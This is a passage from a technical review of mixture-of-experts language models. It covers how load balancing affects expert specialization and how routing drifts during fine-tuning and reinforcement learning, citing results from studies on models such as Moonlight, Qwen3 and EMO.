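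The original version has the same limitation. Shazeer and colleagues penalized the squared coefficient of variation of the load (its variance divided by the square of its mean). When the average probabilities equal the shares, n × Σ fᵢ² equals 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation, so the two penalties rank the cases in the same order.

The gradient doesn't depend on what the experts compute either. Because fᵢ is a count, training treats it as fixed and changes only the probabilities. For a token with probabilities pᵢ, the derivative of the loss with respect to expert j's score is proportional to pⱼ(fⱼ − Σ pᵢfᵢ). If expert 1 has 70% of the load and the other three have 10% each, then for a token with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, this expression is 0.144 for expert 1 and −0.048 for each of the others. Training lowers expert 1's score and raises the others' scores, whatever they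 compute. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* makes this point about the balancing methods in current open models generally.

To detect homogenization, researchers have to compare the experts' outputs. *Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (2026) uses the average squared cosine between the outputs of experts that process the same token. This average is 1 when the outputs are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

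The balancing loss also spreads work evenly across hardware. Large models keep different experts on different processors, and when one expert is overloaded, the others have to wait. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this purpose can conflict with the first, since a model may need uneven specialization while the hardware needs an even load. If the loss's coefficient is too large, balancing the load interferes with learning to predict text.

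### Balancing over a few texts or over many

How much the balancing loss interferes with specialization depends on which tokens it averages over. Training systems split each batch across many processors. Each processor's share, called a micro-batch, may contain only a few texts, often from a single domain. Qiu and colleagues found that most open-source training frameworks compute the loss within each micro-batch and then average the results.

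Suppose one micro-batch contains code and another legal text. A router with specialists sends the code to experts 1 and 2 and the legal text to experts 3 and 4. Over the two micro-batches together, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the load-balancing loss is 1. Within the code micro-batch, two experts get half the tokens each and two get none, so the loss is 4 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 2. The legal micro-batch also gives 2. Four interchangeable generalists would give a loss of 1 in both. Computing the loss per micro-batch therefore favors homogenized experts, while computing it over the global batch is neutral between generalists and specialists.

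Qiu and colleagues trained models that balanced expert use over either a few texts or many. Their smallest had 3.4 billion parameters and used 4 of 64 experts per token, plus some that process every token. After 400 billion tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 7.383 with balancing over 2 texts and 7.199 with balancing over 512. Raising the number of active experts from 4 to 6, which takes far more computation, lowered perplexity by only 0.107. Balancing over more texts also lowered perplexity from 5.778 to 5.603 in a 15-billion-parameter model and from 5.862 to 5.779 in a 43-billion-parameter model.

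Averaging over more tokens also gives a less noisy estimate of the load, which alone might explain the gain. To test this, Qiu and colleagues computed the balancing loss on a random sample from the global batch with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. In a shorter run, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, nearly the same as the full global batch (8.038) and well below the micro-batch (8.167), so the gain came from the diversity of the texts.

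The routing also differed. With micro-batch balancing, no expert handled more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics, while with global balancing, many experts handled more than 20% in mathematics. Many of the same experts were used most for Chinese law, literature and general text, while others were used most for code. Qiu and colleagues suggest that tight balancing partly explains why Mixtral's developers saw no pattern by topic. Another explanation is that Mixtral's experts began as copies.

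They also switched from one version to the other during training:

| Texts balanced over | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from the halfway point | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 after a tenth of training | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from the halfway point | 7.373 |

Loosening the constraint after only a tenth of training recovered about half the benefit, probably because routing settles early. Tightening it halfway through removed nearly all the benefit. Changing the balancing rule can therefore undo an arrangement of experts that formed under the earlier one. Qiu and colleagues measured this only in pretraining and only by perplexity, so the result doesn't show what reapplying a tight balancing loss during fine-tuning would do to the experts' labels.

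### Why balancing removes what tokens share

Proposition 2 of Wang and colleagues offers a possible explanation of these results. It writes each token's hidden state as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is what all tokens in the batch have in common and the ξᵢ are independent differences that average out to zero. It replaces the usual loss with a simpler one, the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and an even split. It also assumes small scores, for which the conversion to probabilities is nearly linear:

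softmax(z) ≈ 1/n + (z − z̄)/n,

where z̄ is the average of the n scores in z. With P as the router matrix, averaging over the tokens cancels the ξᵢ and leaves only Pμ, the part of the scores due to μ. The loss is then approximately

‖Pμ − mean(Pμ)‖² / n².

This loss is zero only if μ adds the same amount to every expert's score. With four experts, if μ adds 0.4 to the first score and nothing to the others, the loss is (0.3² + 3 × 0.1²)/16 = 0.0075. If μ adds 0.4 to all four, the loss is zero, and μ has no effect on which experts the router picks. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the router insensitive to what the tokens have in common.

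In a micro-batch of code, the tokens share the features that mark them as code, which a router would need to send code to particular experts. In a varied global batch, μ contains only what code has in common with recipes and court rulings, so a router can still identify the domain without using it. Wang and colleagues add that μ changes from one small batch to the next, which could keep the router from settling on any informative direction.

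The proposition leaves out the language-modeling loss, so Wang and colleagues expect real routers to weaken the shared direction rather than eliminate it. In gpt-oss-20b, trained with a balancing loss, hidden states became more alike in deeper layers, but the routers responded less to what the states shared, and their scores stayed diverse. Wang and colleagues did not see this weaker response in Trinity Mini and Moonlight, trained without a balancing loss. The comparison fits the proposition but can't isolate the effect of the balancing loss, because those two models also used a different optimizer, Muon, and Trinity's hidden states did not become more alike with depth.

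### Balancing without a loss

Some developers drop the load-balancing loss and adjust expert selection directly. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes loss-free balancing, in which each expert has a bias that the layer adds to its score before picking the top k. After each step, training slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The bias affects which experts run but not how much weight their outputs get.

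Balancing loads with biases instead of a loss avoids a second gradient that competes with the language-modeling loss, but averaging over few texts still causes the same problem. Qiu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.521 when they computed the biases over 4 texts, which was worse than with the balancing loss, and 8.080 when they used 512 texts. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also found that loads became drastically more uneven under this method as the number of experts grew.

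The load-balancing bias makes the router harder to interpret. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Kimi-K3, a large open model, and found layers in which the bias overrode the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens. It occasionally promoted experts that the router's scores ranked below 400th. In such layers, an expert may receive a token mainly because it had spare capacity, so a label inferred from its tokens would partly reflect load balancing.

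Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, compared four methods in small models trained on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts. Besides the loss and the bias, they tested an auction that gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens, and Sinkhorn routing, which approaches an even split by repeated rescaling. They varied the method, its strength and the number of texts it balanced over, for 98 configurations in all. For each they computed two quantities:

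- *Routing purity* is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. They counted only tokens that a classifier could confidently assign to one language. An expert that receives all eight languages equally scores 1/8.
- *Utilization* is Σ min(fᵢ, 1/n), which is 1 when all experts have the same load and falls to 1/n when one expert gets everything.

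When Falke and colleagues balanced over single texts, weakening the loss raised purity and lowered utilization almost linearly. Both were high when they balanced over more texts, and with enough texts all four methods worked well. The benefit disappeared under the common practice of limiting how many tokens each expert can accept at a time and skipping the excess. Purity fell, and strict local balancing again gave the best predictions.

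In models with 9.6 billion parameters, balancing over 64 texts instead of 4 lowered the prediction error at the same utilization, most clearly on specialized text such as mathematics. Falke and colleagues did not report purity for these models, so the claim that the models' experts were more specialized is based on the lower prediction error.

### When the counts look healthy

A failure can go unnoticed even when tokens are counted correctly, because experts differ in how much they contribute to the output. Li, Jin and colleagues investigated this while studying the z-loss, a penalty on large router scores that developers introduced for numerical stability and often treat as a balancing tool. Their models had about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer, 8 of them active.

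MaxVio, a standard measure of imbalance, is the highest expert load minus the average load, divided by the average. Li, Jin and colleagues computed it both from token counts and from the total weight given to each expert's output. The two values can differ. Suppose four tokens go to the expert pairs AB, AC, BD and CD. Each expert gets two tokens, so the count-based MaxVio is 0. If A has a weight of 0.9 in both of its pairs and the other two pairs split their weight evenly, A's total weight is 1.8 against an average of 1, so the weight-based MaxVio is 0.8.

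Li, Jin and colleagues report that a large z-loss coefficient made the last layer's experts collapse, which they could detect with the weight-based measure but not with token counts. They describe a second failure, mostly in early layers, where hidden states are not yet diverse. There the router scored its eighth choice almost as high as its first, so the chosen experts were nearly interchangeable with others. The same z-loss helped in these early layers, so a single number for the whole model could hide opposite changes at different depths.

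Jin and colleagues later found experts that received tokens but did almost nothing with them. In models with 60 billion parameters and 768 experts per layer, the weights of experts in the lowest layers shrank, in some cases to less than a tenth of their initial size. The training loss and the load measures looked normal. Disabling every routed expert in an affected layer hardly changed the model's quality.

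They trace the shrinkage to the optimizer, AdamW, which divides each update by the typical size of the gradient plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. The gradients for these experts were so small that the constant dominated and kept the updates tiny, while weight decay kept pulling the weights toward zero. A smaller constant kept the weights large, but without a matching improvement in test performance. Performance did improve with an additional loss, early in training, that required the first MoE layer to predict the next token itself. In a 180-billion-parameter model, applying this loss for 4,000 of 135,000 steps raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam, by 2.8 points.

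An idle expert still has a routing pattern, so someone could label it without noticing that it is idle. Ranking text by the size of the expert's output, as Herbst and colleagues did, would not reveal this, because even very small outputs can be ranked. Only a test that disables the expert or measures its effect on predictions would. Jin and colleagues also found collapsed layers in released models, including Qwen3.5, so the problem could affect labels that people assign to existing models.

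### Rewarding experts for being different

Balancing alone doesn't make experts differ, so some researchers reward difference directly. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* that homogenization, like collapse, reinforces itself. Balancing sends tokens to experts that don't suit them, so the experts receive similar training and produce similar outputs. The router then has less basis for choosing between them, and its choices become more uniform, which makes the experts' training even more similar. Guo and colleagues expect this to be worst in fine-tuning, where the data are narrow.

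They add two terms to the loss. The orthogonality loss penalizes the part of each expert's output that points in the same direction as the output of another expert processing the same token. The variance loss rewards the router for giving each expert high weight on some tokens and low weight on others. Neither conflicts with load balancing in principle, because experts can have equal loads and still handle different tokens.

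Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three released MoE models on 6,000 examples per benchmark. Compared with the balancing loss alone, the new terms reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45% and raised the variance of the routing scores by more than 150%, with almost no change in load balance. They report performance gains of up to 23.79%. Average accuracy across their 11 benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 32.9% for DeepSeek-MoE-16B, from 34.5% to 39.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 44.3% to 48.7% for Moonlight. The evidence for their account of the cause is less clear. They conclude that fine-tuning with only the balancing loss produces more overlap than fine-tuning with no added loss, but the differences quoted in their text show the opposite, possibly because of a misprint.

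Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, add a loss that rewards the router for using experts differently across domains that people have named. For each domain in a batch, they average the router's probabilities over all the texts with that label. The loss falls as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these averages rises. For code and legal text, for example, the divergence is 0 if both use the experts in the same proportions and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), if they share no experts.

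They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text, with either 3 or 49 domain labels. Average scores on seven benchmarks rose only slightly:

| Model | Balancing loss only | With 3 labels | With 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion parameters | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15 billion parameters | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

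Li, Chen and colleagues also tested how interchangeable the largest model's experts were. They shuffled the rows of one layer's router, so that tokens went to the wrong experts, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Shuffling identical experts would change nothing, so unlike routing counts, this test depends on what the experts do with the tokens. Predictions usually worsened more in the models with the added loss, especially when the shuffled layer was one of a few that were already the most specialized.

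### Are more distinct experts easier to read?

Experts can be completely distinct without being readable. For example, a layer could assign words to experts by the last digit of their position in the vocabulary list. Each expert would handle different words, and shuffling the experts would ruin the model's predictions, but no short description would fit any of them. Guo and colleagues' orthogonality loss allows something similar, because it requires two experts to respond differently to the same token but doesn't prevent each from doing many unrelated jobs, like the expert that handles both preprocessor directives and spices.

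The divergence loss comes closer to producing readable experts because its domains have names. But it applies to averages over a whole domain, so it doesn't determine how experts divide the work within mathematics or Chinese law. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, prove that a one-layer MoE transformer can give each task in a simple artificial language its own expert. In their experiments on synthetic data, losses that used the task labels matched experts to tasks much more clearly than the standard losses did, but ordinary text is harder to divide into tasks.

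Forcing a readable division on every token can also make a model worse at predicting text. Falke and colleagues built a reference router that reserved four experts for each language. When they applied this rule to all tokens, the model predicted text worse than with learned routing. Although the data had been chosen for clean divisions, the model did best when they applied the rule to only the half of the tokens most typical of one language and let the router assign the rest freely, including digits, punctuation and other general tokens.

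Qiu and colleagues say global balancing produces "interpretable specialization", but their evidence is mainly how often each domain uses each expert, and they acknowledge that they did not validate it more rigorously. The published version of *Demons in the Detail* adds that the Qwen3 MoE models use global balancing. This complicates Herbst and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 and Mixtral. They found cleaner neurons in Qwen3 and credited sparser routing, but the developers may also have balanced the two models differently.

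A direct test would apply Lasy and colleagues' retest of expert descriptions to two models that differ only in their balancing or specialization loss. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Li, Chen and colleagues report such a test, though both groups trained suitable pairs of models.

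## Do experts keep their roles through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Further training can make an expert's label wrong in two ways. The router may send the expert different tokens, or the expert's weights may change so that it does something else with the same tokens. Researchers have mostly studied routing, because they can measure it by running the same text through a model before and after training and comparing which experts the router picks. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for ordinary fine-tuning in *Router Prior Bias*, and several other groups have done it for reinforcement learning.

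### How far routing moves in a short fine-tuning run

Lee and colleagues used Moonlight-16B-A3B, an open model that picks 6 of 64 experts for each token in each MoE layer and runs two others on every token. They fine-tuned it on 20,000 question-answer pairs in either mathematics or coding, for five passes over the data (782 steps). They trained one version only on the task and another with an added load-balancing loss, although Moonlight's own design balances its experts with a bias instead. They then ran about 5,000 tokens of unseen text from the same domain through the original and tuned models.

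Their measure for individual tokens is the top-k overlap. If the original router picks the set of experts S for a token and the tuned router picks S′, the overlap is

|S ∩ S′| / k,

averaged over tokens and layers. For example, if a token used to go to experts 3, 8, 15, 22, 40 and 51 and now goes to 3, 8, 22, 30, 47 and 60, the overlap is 3/6 = 0.5.

After fine-tuning on the task alone, the overlap was 0.469 for mathematics and 0.482 for code, so the router had replaced more than half of its choices. With the load-balancing loss, the overlap fell further, to 0.420 and 0.391.

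Two random choices of 6 experts from 64 would have an average overlap of 6/64, or 0.094. But that baseline assumes the router uses all the experts equally, and Moonlight's router doesn't. By one measure Lee and colleagues report, Moonlight effectively uses only 20% to 28% of its experts on text from a single domain. If both random choices came from the same 16 experts, a quarter of the total, their average overlap would be 0.375. So a good part of the remaining overlap may come from the router using some experts more often in general, rather than from it sending tokens back to their old experts.

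An overlap near 0.5 doesn't show whether a label still fits. Suppose an expert labeled as closing LaTeX brackets also handles a mixture of other tokens. After further training, it might keep the brackets and lose the rest, which would make the label more accurate, or lose the brackets, which would make the label wrong. The overlap could be the same in both cases. It also counts the expert with the largest weight the same as the one that barely made the top six, though replacing the latter may hardly change the output.

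### Do experts keep working in the same groups?

Lee and colleagues also examined which experts the router tends to pick together. For each layer, they built a graph in which the connection between experts i and j has a weight equal to the share of tokens that go to both. They kept the strongest 10% of the connections and used the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding densely connected groups, to divide the experts into communities. To compare the communities before and after fine-tuning, they computed the normalized mutual information,

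NMI = 2 I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y)).

X is an expert's community in the original model, and Y is its community in the tuned model. H measures how varied the communities are, and I measures how much knowing an expert's community in one model helps predict its community in the other. For example, four experts might start in the communities {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If fine-tuning doesn't change these communities, the NMI is 1. If they become {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the NMI is 0, because knowing an expert's old community doesn't help predict its new one.

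This community NMI was 0.575 for mathematics and 0.588 for code after plain fine-tuning, and 0.554 and 0.544 with the load-balancing loss. These values look like moderate retention, but they depend on the threshold for keeping connections. Keeping 5% instead of 10% raised the value for mathematics to 0.729, and keeping 20% lowered it to 0.410, although the order of the training methods stayed the same.

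The experts' popularity also accounts for most of the NMI score. Lee and colleagues generated random graphs that kept each expert's popularity from the real model but paired the experts at random, and the real graphs scored only 0.037 to 0.091 higher. A community NMI of 0.58 is therefore weak evidence that particular groups of experts survived.

### Holding the router near its starting point

The method that gives *Router Prior Bias* its name pulls the router toward its original choices during fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues run the original model on each training example and average its router's probabilities, separately for the question and the answer. This gives each expert e an average probability πₑ, which they limit to a fixed range to avoid extreme values. They turn it into a bias,

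bₑ = log πₑ − (the average of log π over all experts),

and add β × bₑ to the current router's score for that expert before the top k are picked. With four experts whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the biases are 0.69, 0.69, −0.69 and −0.69. If β is 1, a token can still go to expert 3 instead of expert 1, but only if its own score for expert 3 is at least 1.39 higher. They call this soft anchoring because the router can override the bias. They remove the bias after training, so their measurements describe the router alone.

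The paper also tests three simpler anchors. Router-L2 penalizes moving the router's weights away from their original values, another penalizes changes in the router's scores, and the third penalizes changes in its probabilities. All four anchors performed about equally well. The table compares two of them with the unanchored versions. Each cell gives the result for mathematics, then code, and accuracy is the average on benchmarks from the training domain.

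| Training of Moonlight | Top-k overlap | Community NMI | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 0.469 / 0.482 | 0.575 / 0.588 | 29.4 / 28.3 |
| With load-balancing loss | 0.420 / 0.391 | 0.554 / 0.544 | 31.9 / 30.7 |
| Router Prior Bias | 0.485 / 0.481 | 0.631 / 0.629 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Router-L2 | 0.480 / 0.486 | 0.628 / 0.632 | 44.4 / 41.5 |

Anchoring raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points over plain fine-tuning. It also helped outside the training domain, where the model trained on mathematics scored 19.5% with Router Prior Bias and 15.7% without it.

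The gains did not carry over to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. After training on mathematics, its average over nine benchmarks was 57.6% with Router Prior Bias and 57.0% with plain fine-tuning, a difference within the noise. After training on code, plain fine-tuning did slightly better, with 64.1% against 63.1%. Even on Moonlight, the advantage shrank to about one point with a larger set of mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say which property of a model predicts whether anchoring helps. The results for the load-balancing loss were more consistent. Training with it gave the lowest average in all three comparisons, though the gap was within the noise when Qwen3 was trained on code.

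Anchoring did little to keep tokens with their old experts. On code, accuracy rose by 13 points while the overlap stayed at 0.48. The anchored models have a higher community NMI, but on mathematics their lead disappears once the random graphs' NMI is subtracted. The remaining margin is 0.053 for plain fine-tuning and 0.050 for Router Prior Bias.

### Freezing the router or the experts

Router-L2's penalty applies directly to the router's weights, yet half of the routing choices still changed. Fine-tuning also changes the hidden states that reach the router, so routing would probably change even if the router's weights were frozen.

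Freezing the router is nevertheless common. Lee and colleagues note that the fine-tuning toolkit Unsloth disables router training. They argue that this limits how far a model can adapt, but they do not report results for a frozen router.

Other methods freeze some of the experts, such as those least relevant to the new task. A frozen expert still computes the same function of its input, which protects its role better than any constraint on the router does. But its input can change because earlier layers may still be training, and it may also receive different tokens. A label such as "completes chemical suffixes" could then still be true of the expert's function but describe little of what the expert does in the tuned model.

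### Forcing the choice of experts

To test whether keeping the communities caused the gain in accuracy, Lee and colleagues replaced the soft bias with a hard assignment that overrode the router's selection. During training, every token of a question went to the six experts with the highest average probability for the question in the original model, and every token of the answer went to the six highest for the answer. Community NMI rose slightly above its level with the soft bias, to 0.634 for mathematics and 0.642 for code, but the average over nine benchmarks fell from 28.4% to 24.1% for mathematics and from 39.7% to 31.5% for code.

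They then shuffled the experts' identities before forcing the choice, so that training sent tokens to experts from unrelated communities. This gave the highest community NMI, 0.642 for mathematics and 0.650 for code. The resulting models were by far the worst, averaging 3.6% and 18.0% respectively. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model trained on mathematics scored 3.4%, whereas Moonlight had scored 44.6% before any fine-tuning and 76.4% with soft anchoring.

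Lee and colleagues conclude that preserved communities are a by-product of soft anchoring, not the source of its benefits. They attribute the worst model's high NMI to the measure's poor resolution on weakly clustered graphs, so the score isn't evidence that the original routing survived. Community NMI can therefore rank a badly damaged model as the best preserved. The forced assignment may have done the damage by changing the experts' roles, because the experts adapted during training to tokens that the router would not have sent them. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

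A milder test supports the same conclusion. Shuffling experts only within communities and applying the result as a soft bias lowered the average by about one point or less, even though the shuffle changed roughly half of the experts that the bias favored. The benefit of anchoring therefore doesn't depend on sending tokens back to exactly the same experts.

None of these experiments shows whether an expert keeps a role that a person can describe. Lee and colleagues measured which experts the router picks and how well the model performs, but not what the experts or communities do. The reinforcement learning studies discussed below don't label experts before and after training either. Researchers could test this with descriptions like those Lasy and colleagues wrote for the experts of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. They could write the descriptions from the original model, score them on the tuned model's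 routing, and see how far the scores fall.

### Routing drift in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually uses separate software to generate the model's responses (the inference engine) and to compute the updates (the training engine). Developers often use one batch of responses for several updates to save computation, so after the first update, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the responses.

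Algorithms such as GRPO correct for this by multiplying each token's contribution by a ratio,

wₜ = π_new(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ),

where π_old(yₜ) is the probability of token yₜ under the model that generated it and π_new(yₜ) its probability under the current model. If the ratio moves too far from 1, the algorithm limits its effect. In an MoE model, the ratio can jump because the router now picks different experts for the token. Researchers therefore treat routing drift, the change in which experts the router picks for the same input, mainly as a threat to stable training.

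Some of the difference comes from rounding rather than learning. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, used an inference engine to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, then ran the answers through the training engine with the same weights. The two engines round numbers slightly differently, which can swap two experts that are nearly tied for the last place in the top k. About 10% of the routing decisions (one per token per layer) differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

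Qwen3-30B-A3B picks eight experts per decision, so if most of the differing decisions involved a single swap, only a little over 1% of the chosen experts changed. Rounding therefore can't explain why Moonlight's router replaced half of its choices.

Actual updates change the routing further. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, report that each update of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base changes roughly 10% of the experts activated for the same response. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PR²*, measured a smaller change in the same model at the end of a GRPO run that used each batch for two updates. The current router's choices matched the earlier ones exactly in 76.9% of decisions and differed by one expert in 19.6%, so a little over 3% of the chosen experts differed overall.

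These studies compare routes that are only a few updates apart, and none reports how much of the original routing remains at the end of a run. That can't be calculated from the single-update figures, because it depends on whether the changes accumulate. If every update permanently replaced a random 10% of the choices, about 12% of the original choices would be left after 20 updates (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), but if the same choices between nearly tied experts kept flipping back and forth, almost 90% might still match.

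It is also unclear whether drift slows during a run. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that the share of tokens with unchanged routing rose steadily under their training method. But Dong and colleagues found that under plain GRPO, agreement between the stored and current routes fell during training.

### Equal probabilities can hide different routes

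Monitoring a model's outputs will not necessarily reveal that its routing has changed. Jin, Wang and colleagues show this with a simple example in *Router Drift Control* (2026). Suppose a token goes to K experts. K − 1 of them stay the same, but the other is expert A when the model generates the response and expert B when it trains on it. If A and B produce the same output for this token and have the same weight, the layer's output doesn't change. The token's probability doesn't change either, so the ratio wₜ is exactly 1.

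The update still modifies B and leaves A unchanged. Repeated over many tokens, this could teach B a job that A used to do, with no visible sign in the probabilities. Experts won't be exactly equal in practice, but homogenized experts will come close, so their labels could most easily become wrong without a visible change in the output.

### Replaying routes

A widely used remedy is routing replay. The software stores which experts processed each token and forces the model to use the same ones when it trains on the response. The current router still computes the weights:

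gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), with the sum running over the stored experts.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two versions of routing replay. Vanilla routing replay takes the stored routes from the training engine, run with the weights that generated the responses. Rollout routing replay, which Ma and colleagues introduced, takes them from the inference engine, so it also removes routing differences due to rounding. In their tests, it halved the divergence between the two engines' token probabilities from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a comparable dense model. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important MoE-specific change for stability in its model, which picks one expert per token.

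Replay makes the routing consistent only within a batch, so it doesn't ensure that experts keep their roles. The router keeps learning during the update, the updated router picks the experts for the next batch, and the software stores those new choices. Nothing in the procedure refers back to the original model. Even within a batch, replay doesn't stop an expert's weights from changing.

Replaying old routes also has drawbacks. If the current router would pick an expert that is missing from the stored route, that expert learns nothing from the token. Jin, Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting update can differ from the one the model's own routing would give, and *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* notes that replay changes the policy that training optimizes.

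Dong and colleagues address this problem by predicting the drift. They add a small component to each router that learns how its scores are about to change, use the predicted experts to generate responses, and replay those expert choices during training. The stored routes then matched the current router's choices exactly in 91.5% of decisions, compared with 88.8% for ordinary replay. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 35.7% with ordinary replay to 47.7%. The method makes training follow the router's new choices sooner, which is the opposite of what keeping the old labels would require.

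### Filtering, reweighting and ignoring drift

Jin, Wang and colleagues let the current router choose freely and discard the responses whose routing has changed most. For each response and layer, they compute the share u(e) of all expert selections that went to expert e, once during generation and once during training. The drift score is

D = ½ Σ |u_gen(e) − u_train(e)|,

averaged over the layers. They drop the 8% of responses with the highest scores, comparing only responses of similar length.

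The filter helped most when the model had been updated many times since generating the responses. With 16 updates per batch, it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 70.6% to 77.0% over a method that corrects only the token probabilities. With one update per batch, it lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 78.5%.

The score can miss changes that make expert labels wrong, because it adds up expert use over the whole response. If one token moves from expert A to expert B and another moves from B to A, the shares stay the same and D is zero. In a response with equal amounts of Python and legal text, a Python expert and a legal expert could exchange all their tokens and the filter would not detect the swap.

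Zhang and colleagues keep every response but give less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted. They compare the current and earlier router scores of the experts that originally processed a token, and multiply the token's contribution by

γ = exp(−average |log r_new − log r_old|).

If every score has halved, γ is 0.5. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 74.2% on five mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 71.5% after training with GRPO and 77.1% after training with this method.

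Zhang and colleagues also tried freezing the router and two forms of replay on a small model with eight experts per layer, one of them active. None of these made training stable enough. The replay results conflict with those on Qwen3-30B-A3B, perhaps because the models differ in size and number of active experts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that freezing fails because the original router may not suit the new goal.

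Zheng and colleagues instead make training less sensitive to routing drift. Their algorithm, GSPO, replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response, which changes much less when a few tokens switch experts. Training was stable without replay, and the Qwen team used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. Developers who use such an algorithm no longer need to track routing to keep training stable, so they may have no practical reason to check whether an expert's role has changed.

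### Models trained to have separable groups of experts

The models discussed so far all acquired their division of labor as a by-product of pretraining. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried to build it in by making all the tokens of a document share a limited pool of experts. Their router averages its probabilities over the document, keeps the d experts with the highest averages, and picks each token's eight experts from that pool. Documents about similar subjects tend to get similar pools, even without subject labels. During pretraining, d varies at random from document to document so that the model learns to work with pools of different sizes. The method also needs load balancing over many documents, because balancing over only a few would push the router to spread each document's tokens across all the experts.

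Wang, Bhagia and Min trained the model on a trillion tokens. It has 128 experts per layer, one of which runs on every token. When they kept only the 32 experts per layer most relevant to an exam subject, accuracy fell by about 1 point. With 16 experts, it fell by about 3 points. A standard MoE model with the same architecture and data lost about 10 points with 32 experts and about 15 with 16.

They also grouped tokens by their routing. In the standard model, the groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions and definite articles, while in EMO they corresponded to subjects such as health, film reviews and US politics. The full EMO model scored about the same as the standard one on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) but slightly worse on GSM8K (12.0% against 13.9%).

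The deletion test is stronger evidence of roles than routing counts, because it shows what the remaining experts can do without the others. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) applied a related test to Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model. It fixed a map of expert families in advance, disabled experts, and found that the apparent modularity "mostly dissolves".

Wang, Bhagia and Min then fine-tuned the reduced versions of EMO on examples from each domain:

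| Experts kept per layer | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 12.0 | 27.8 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 41.7 | 11.7 | 27.5 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 12.2 | 28.3 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 6.9 | 23.3 |

After fine-tuning, 16 experts per layer did as well on GSM8K as all 128, so the selected experts could learn the task without the others. But the other experts were deleted before fine-tuning, so the router could not send tokens to them. The experiment doesn't show whether the groups would stay separate if someone fine-tuned all 128 experts together, as most users would.

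A smaller trial comes closer to answering that question. Wang, Bhagia and Min fine-tuned a group of 32 experts on its own, then put it back into the full model in place of the originals. The full model improved, so the retrained experts still worked with the others, but it did not do as well as the group alone. This may be because the full model's router sends some tokens to experts outside the group.

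*EMO* suggests using the model's expert groups to monitor it after deployment. For example, if a mathematics question strongly activated the creative writing group, a developer could investigate. This would require the groups to keep their subjects through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, but *EMO* analyzes those subjects only in the pretrained model.

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues aim for modules with "brain-like specialization" in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025). When builders choose a module's role in advance, the module has a label before training, as in a concept bottleneck. Researchers can then easily test whether it keeps that role by disabling it before and after end-to-end tuning and checking whether the same tasks suffer.

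A further experiment with EMO shows how quickly later training can reorganize experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min took the standard model, already trained on a trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with the shared pools. When they then kept only 32 experts, its MMLU score fell 3.5 points, from 42.3% to 38.8%. EMO lost 1.4 points, and a standard model without the extra training lost roughly 10. Training on 5% as much text as in pretraining therefore created much of the separation. A comparable amount of training without the shared pools might remove it, especially with a load-balancing loss computed over a few documents at a time.

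## Why do concepts in a bottleneck come to carry more than their names say?

A unit in a concept bottleneck can predict the concept it is named for almost perfectly and still leak other information about the answer. This leakage can begin during the original training, before any fine-tuning. How much a bottleneck leaks depends partly on how developers train the detector, which turns the input into concepts, and the head, which turns the concepts into an answer.

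### Where the task loss reaches the concepts

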